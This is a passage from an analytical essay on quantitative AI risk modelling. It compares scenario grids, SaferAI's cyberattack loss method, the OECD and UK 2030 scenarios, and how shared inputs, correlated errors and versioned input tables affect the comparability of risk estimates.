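| High | 15% | $150 million | $600 million |

The largest loss is 30 times the smallest. Two teams could agree on every number in the table and still report different losses, say $80 million and $150 million, because the first assumed weak models that many people can access and the second assumed strong models that few can. The higher figure wouldn't necessarily mean the second team is more worried about AI.

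Matching results can also mislead, because teams can reach the same figure from different assumptions. A team that assumes middle capability and 400 attempts estimates $200 million, and so does a team that assumes high capability, 100 attempts and a cost of $13.3 million per success.

The choice of cell also affects what the ministry should do. A $60 million programme that prevents half of the losses is worth its price in three of the six cells. Two advisers who used different cells could therefore disagree about whether to fund it, even if they agreed on its cost and effectiveness.

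Once the teams name the scenario cells they used, each can run its own model on the other's cell. Suppose the first team reruns its model with high capability and 100 attempts and gets $90 million, while the second team got $150 million for the same cell. The remaining $60 million difference must come from how the two models treat attacks, so the teams can look for the cause there.

### How risk models take in capability evidence

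The most detailed published method comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps, which they developed mainly on cyberattacks:

1. Choose a representative set of attacks, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method.
2. Break each attack down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the steps they have to complete and the damage from a success.
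3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who use little or no AI. This is the baseline.
4. Choose key risk indicators, such as benchmark scores, that show how much an AI model might help.
5. Ask experts how a given score would change each quantity.
6. Combine the experts' ranges in a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random values from them to produce a distribution of annual losses.

The expected loss for one kind of attack is:

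Annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that every step succeeds × damage per success

The result can support a claim such as, with 90% confidence, expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion if an AI model scores above a certain level on a benchmark. Murray and colleagues don't claim that the method works for more diffuse harms, such as disruption of the labour market. A department that studies jobs would need another kind of risk model, though it could start from the same scenario.

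A modest change in capability can have a large effect because attacks have several steps. If AI raises the chance of success at each of four independent steps from 38% to 62%, the chance that all four succeed rises from about 2% to about 15%. That increase spans the whole grid, from the top row to the bottom.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) stresses that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, not its output. A developer that reports only its model's score on a hacking test has supplied evidence for one part of the risk model, but hasn't estimated how many criminals will use the AI or how much their victims will lose.

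### Two meanings of "scenario"

Risk modellers usually use "scenario" to mean a pathway from a hazard to a harm, such as a criminal group using AI to break into a hospital's network. The UK and OECD scenarios describe whole futures in which many such pathways are possible. An analyst needs both, because the future determines roughly what AI can do and who has it, while the pathway shows how that leads to damage.

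The two are hard to connect because the risk model needs a benchmark score, while the OECD's "Progress continues" scenario describes capability in terms of professional tasks that take a person a month. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that SaferAI's companion study of cyberattacks uses two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, as its main indicators. Somebody would have to estimate how an AI system that can do a month of professional work would score on them. It might well score near the maximum, where benchmark scores are little help in judging how much more dangerous one system is than another.

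Two teams could easily convert the same description of the "Progress continues" scenario into success rates of 5% and 15%, and their results would then differ by a factor of three. A scenario set meant for risk analysis should therefore include the indicators that risk models use, or at least an agreed way to derive them.

### Common inputs and different models

Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, report no consensus on best practice, although the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to use "state of the art" methods. Touzet and colleagues find the field split into capability benchmarks, safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and partial quantitative studies. They say most work treats pathways and numbers separately, so researchers often quantify what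 they can measure rather than what matters most for the harm.

Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos of SaferAI are authors of both papers and of the methodology paper, so the two papers aren't independent evidence. They also have their own method to promote. But the complaint is easy to believe, because readers can see for themselves that published evaluations rarely end with an estimate of harm.

Common inputs would remove only part of the fragmentation. Besides SaferAI's chain of steps, Jackson and colleagues discuss Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that feed into it. A network can include defenders' security measures and show how one weakness makes another more likely, but in its standard form it can't represent a loop, such as attackers changing tactics after defenders respond. If one team uses a chain and another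 uses a network, their outputs are difficult to compare even when they study the same attack.

How a risk model treats dependence can matter as much as its inputs. In the four-step attack, the average chance of success is 38% per step. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 2% of the time. But if the AI model is equally likely to be weak, with a 20% chance at each step, or strong, with a 56% chance, the attack succeeds 5% of the time. The average for each step is still 38%, but the steps tend to succeed together. This moves the estimate from the low row of the grid to the middle one.

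Jackson and colleagues think this kind of dependence is common. A model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Yet most current risk models assume independence, partly because ten quantities form 45 pairs and nobody has data on most of those pairs. A table of common inputs should therefore specify which quantities are correlated, or teams will make different assumptions.

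Teams could also share parts of the models themselves. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do in real intrusions, gives cybersecurity modellers a common list of steps. The workshop found no equivalent for biological weapons, large-scale manipulation or loss of control over AI systems.

The workshop's participants largely agreed that the field needs several models, because different decisions call for different models and because disagreement between models shows which assumptions matter. Two models might put annual damage at $50 million and $200 million but both rank software repairs above vetting users. That ranking may be enough for a ministry choosing between the two policies. But if the models also had different inputs, the ministry couldn't tell whether the fourfold gap came from how the models work or from their assumptions about 2030.

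### What the safety report took from the OECD

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is the clearest case of one organisation adopting another's AI scenarios. The OECD worked with the report's team to include the four OECD scenarios for 2030 in the chapter on future capabilities. For each scenario, the report describes what AI systems can do and how progress might lead there, and gives a historical comparison. It compares stalled progress to the speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off around 1960, and accelerating progress to DNA sequencing.

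The passage leaves out some detail that a modeller would want, including the OECD's scores on nine indicators and its eight variants, and refers readers to the full paper. In the original, Hobbs and colleagues write that under "Progress slows" AI handles well-defined tasks that take people hours or days. The report refers only to "longer or more complex tasks", so an analyst who worked from it alone would have no number for that scenario.

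The OECD says its paper "contributed empirical foresight to the safety assessment" in the report. The report includes the paper's four scenarios, but there is no documentation of how they affected its assessment of risk. The chapter on risks opens by sorting them into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, without referring to the scenarios, and the OECD doesn't name any risk estimate calculated separately for each scenario. Including the scenarios probably helped readers think about a range of futures, which is a looser use than giving several risk analyses the same inputs.

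The scenarios also leave most assumptions about deployment to the user. According to the same chapter, programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years, while medical AI that performs well in research often takes another three to five years to be widely used in hospitals. Two studies could therefore both assume "Progress continues" but use different columns of the grid.

The cause of a given level of capability can also matter. The report lists several possible reasons for a stall, including diminishing returns from larger training runs, limited access to computing resources and a large fall in investment. The reason might not matter to a cybersecurity analyst, but it would to an economist, because a collapse in investment could put people out of work whatever AI systems can do. "Progress stalls" could therefore be a common input for cybersecurity studies but an ambiguous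 one for economic studies.

### One department's version of the UK baseline

The Government Office for Science says that departments across government have used its scenarios to stress-test policies. The 2026 edition describes in detail how one of them, the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC), did so.

DHSC decided that the important question for health was how the UK would use advanced AI, not whether it would exist. It therefore assumed high capability and chose the three scenarios that fitted this assumption. It extended them further into the future and examined how each would affect patients, staff, equity, and the health and care systems. Interviews with clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector helped the team check whether the results were credible.

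The department also changed what the axes mean:

| Axis | Question in the UK set | Question in DHSC's version |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Who develops the best systems, and who can use them? | Does the UK have the infrastructure to deploy AI at scale, and whom does it depend on? |
| Security | Do AI systems stay under control, and how far do malicious people exploit them? | Can governance manage the risks without holding back competitiveness? |
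| Adoption | How widely do people use AI, and with how much autonomy? | How deeply does the health and care system integrate AI, and does it get locked in to a platform? |
| Global cooperation | How far do countries cooperate on AI? | Does the UK build or buy its AI, and can it influence international standards? |

These are sensible questions for a health department, and the Government Office for Science encourages this kind of adaptation. But if a finance ministry kept the original meaning of "security", the two departments could both write about a security failure in Take-Off and mean different things. An adapted scenario needs new labels wherever a term's meaning has changed.

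Capability was also only partly held constant, because AI is much stronger in Take-Off than in the other two scenarios. If hospitals do worse in Take-Off, the stronger AI could be the reason.

The exercise shows that a department can use the scenarios to organise its thinking. It produced qualitative findings about one sector, so it can't show whether a shared baseline makes separate estimates comparable. A better test would be to compare published results from two departments that used the same scenario and the same definitions. The Government Office for Science describes no such comparison. The shared baseline is still an ambition, as the foreword to the Office's report states.

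### Energy and economic estimates

Energy planners would gain a lot from common scenarios, because data centres and power lines take years to build. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the largest training runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts if current growth continues. It also cites a survey in which the median forecast was that AI would use 7.4% of American electricity by the end of 2030. Neither the extrapolation nor the forecast comes with separate values for stalled, slower or accelerating progress, although the four scenarios are in the same chapter.

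A grid operator who wanted to know how much power AI would need if progress stalled would therefore have to work out the link alone. Even the direction of some effects is unclear. Companies might stop building larger training clusters, but they might also run existing models far more as prices fell. Hobbs and colleagues expect people to keep finding new uses for AI even if progress stalls.

The International Energy Agency developed its own scenarios for data centres' electricity use in *Energy and AI* (2025), with a base case and three alternatives. It published them before the OECD and UK sets of 2026, so it couldn't have used those. Economic modellers also tend to use their own assumptions. Epoch AI's *GATE*, for example, calculates growth from its own thresholds for automation. Anyone combining the energy agency's electricity demand with *GATE*'s economic growth would first have to check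 whether the two assume similar futures.

The Government Office for Science says more detailed work on automation, productivity and growth is under way in the government's Future of Work Unit and a planned AI Economics Institute. It doesn't say whether that work will use the five scenarios. Using them would be a good early trial of the baseline, since economists could publish a figure for each scenario for other departments to use.

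### A retracted paper in the supervisors' scenarios

Financial supervisors already use common scenarios for climate risk. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and supervisors, publishes scenarios that quantify variables such as carbon prices, energy use and economic output. Supervisors can ask many banks to test their loans against the same scenario. If two banks report different losses, the supervisor knows the difference isn't due to different assumptions about carbon prices.

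An error can also spread through the system. For the November 2024 edition, the NGFS adopted a new method for estimating the economic damage from warming, taken from a paper that Kotz, Levermann and Wenz had published in *Nature* that year. Other researchers later found that anomalous data from one country, Uzbekistan, had strongly influenced the results, and the authors retracted the paper in December 2025.

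Any bank that used those damage figures inherited the problem, however careful its own work was. Agreement between banks about the damage would have been no safeguard, because they used the same source. The retraction doesn't show that climate damage is small. Carbon prices and energy use came largely from other models, so a user could replace the damage estimate and keep much of the rest. This is a fairly strong argument for modular design, provided that users know where each number came from.

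An equivalent for AI might be a benchmark with faulty answers or a mistake in converting scores into success rates. The error in METR's curve-fitting software was a mild case, since it was small and METR found and corrected it itself.

### Errors that don't average out

To compare the benefits and drawbacks of sharing inputs, suppose the inputs add a typical error of 40% to a loss estimate, and each team's own model adds another 40%. All the errors are independent, except that teams using the same inputs have the same input error.

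| Typical error in | Each team has its own inputs | All teams share inputs |
|---|---|---|
| The difference between two teams' results | 80% | 57% |
| The average of ten teams' results | 18% | 42% |

Sharing inputs makes the comparison more accurate, because the input error is the same on both sides and cancels out. It makes the average less accurate, because all the teams repeat the same error, whereas errors in separately chosen inputs would partly offset each other. With ten teams sharing inputs, adding another 90 would reduce the error of the average only from 42% to 40%.

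When studies use the same inputs, their agreement is weak evidence that their results are right. A minister told that ten teams all expect losses of about $200 million should ask how many different sets of inputs the teams used.

In practice the gap is smaller than it looks in the table, because teams with "their own" inputs often read the same papers. A common source is worse when it is hidden, because nobody allows for it. The best reply to the fear that common scenarios would create shared error is probably that much of this error already exists, and an official table would at least make it visible.

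Anchoring is harder to remove. Murray's method relies on experts' judgement, and an expert who has just read that the middle case is 5% will probably give an answer close to 5%. Such answers then seem to support the published table independently, although the table influenced them. Researchers can reduce the effect by asking for estimates before and after they show experts the table, and recording both.

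Language models are a newer source of shared error. Murray and colleagues explore using them as extra estimators, because few people know both AI and a given field of risk well. Jackson and colleagues report some promising results, but also biases, inconsistency between models and circularity, because the models used to estimate risk share an architecture with the systems being assessed. Teams that query the same model share its errors even when their input tables differ. The published scenarios may also be in the model's training data.

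### Several suppliers, but the same people

The obvious remedy is to get inputs from more than one group. If three independent groups each produced a table and all ten teams used all three, the error of the average in the example would fall from 42% to 26%. Teams could still compare results table by table.

The existing suppliers are less independent of one another than they appear. Hamish Hobbs drafted the OECD's scenarios, and the Government Office for Science lists him among the outside experts who reviewed or advised on the UK set. The OECD paper acknowledges members of the safety report's writing team and an expert from the UK's AI Security Institute, which helped produce the UK scenarios. The UK report cites the safety report as evidence. All three documents use METR's time horizons.

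This overlap is natural in a small field. It brings in people who know the subject and may keep the scenario sets from contradicting each other by accident. But if METR's tasks turn out to be a poor guide to ordinary work, all three sets are likely to be wrong in the same direction. A useful second supplier of scenarios would start from different evidence, such as companies' records of which jobs they have handed over to AI.

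Participants in the workshop also liked the idea of a body like the IPCC, which would compare independently built models and publish an overall view. Jackson and colleagues point out that governments have put pressure on the IPCC, and that it has tended to understate how fast the climate was changing. AI developers have strong commercial reasons to want low estimates. They could focus their lobbying on a single official table, which is one more reason to prefer several.

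### Policies already inside the scenario

The UK's 2026 scenarios are meant to leave out intervention by the UK government, but Augmented Growth seems to include some by accident. In that scenario, allies "including the EU and Five Eyes nations" have established shared safety standards for the most capable systems, and the report's glossary lists the UK as a member of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. A department would therefore struggle to use the scenario to test whether the UK should help set up such standards, because the UK has apparently already done so.

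Other governments would find more of their own policy choices built into the scenarios. In the Take-Off scenario, the American government controls access to the best systems and gives its allies limited access several months later. A British analyst can treat this as an outside condition, but for an American analyst it is a policy choice that the scenario fixes in advance. The Government Office for Science hopes that other governments will find the scenarios useful, but a set that is neutral about one government's policies can still be biased about those of another.

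Leaving out new policy may also make a loss estimate much higher than anyone expects, because governments are unlikely to do nothing for four years. Publishers should list the laws and controls that each scenario assumes, by country and date. Users could then remove the law or control they want to test.

### Versions, triggers and old results

AI scenarios go out of date quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, gives 2.5 hours as the 50% time horizon that AI systems had reached in 2025. The Government Office for Science gives 12 hours for February 2026. At the report's rate of one doubling about every seven months, 2.5 hours would have grown to only about 8 hours in a full year. An analyst who treated the 2.5-hour figure as current would have started every projection too low by a factor of almost five.

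Most workshop participants preferred to update risk models when the evidence changes, not only on fixed dates. Jackson and colleagues mention the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack or the failure of a central assumption as possible triggers. This would keep the inputs current, but frequent changes make it harder to compare studies from different months. Participants also worried that the field has too few people and too little money to keep its models up to date.

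Version numbers resolve most of this conflict if publishers keep the old versions available. Suppose a team estimated a loss of $200 million with version 1, using 400 attempts and a 5% chance of success. Version 2 raises the chance to 8%, and the team gets $320 million when it reruns its old model. The team has also improved its model, which now gives $260 million with version 2. The rerun shows that the new inputs added $120 million and the new model subtracted $60 million. Without it, readers would know only that the estimate had risen by $60 million, and they might conclude that very little had changed.

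The baseline without AI needs a date too. As criminals build AI into their ordinary work, researchers will find it harder to observe attacks that don't use it. Jackson and colleagues expect that researchers may then have to estimate AI's contribution through experiments with recruited participants. Suppose one study compares attackers in 2030 with those in 2022, and another compares them with those in 2026, who already had capable AI models. The second study will report a smaller effect from AI even if both forecast the same losses.

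### What an input table might contain

A supplier could publish a short table for each cell of its matrix. For the cell with middle capability and 400 attempts a year, it might look like this (all the entries are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 2.1, which replaces 2.0; both remain available |
| Period | Average for the calendar year 2030 |
| Capability | Hacking tasks, 50% and 80% time horizons, with a low and a high value for each |
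| Chance of success per attempt | 5% (range 2–10%) |
| Attempts per year | 400 (range 150–1,000), against organisations in one country |
| Access | Anyone can download models about six months behind the best |
| What moves together | Higher capability goes with more attempts |
| Policies assumed | No vetting of users; export controls as of January 2027 |
| Sources | Named separately for each number, with the date of the data |
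| Review if | A downloadable model passes a stated hacking test |

A study would then cite the version and cell it used and list any changes. Damage per success isn't included because it depends on backups, insurance and the kind of organisation. Each team should estimate it for the victims it studies.

Publishing such tables could help an attacker, because they list in detail which steps in an attack AI makes easier. Participants in the workshop favoured giving trusted technical bodies more detail than the public. For most purposes, teams can compare their results using only the overall chance of success, the number of attempts and the assumptions about access, which reveal very little about how to carry out an attack. The step-by-step probabilities could stay with a smaller group, though outsiders would then have to trust that group's calculations.
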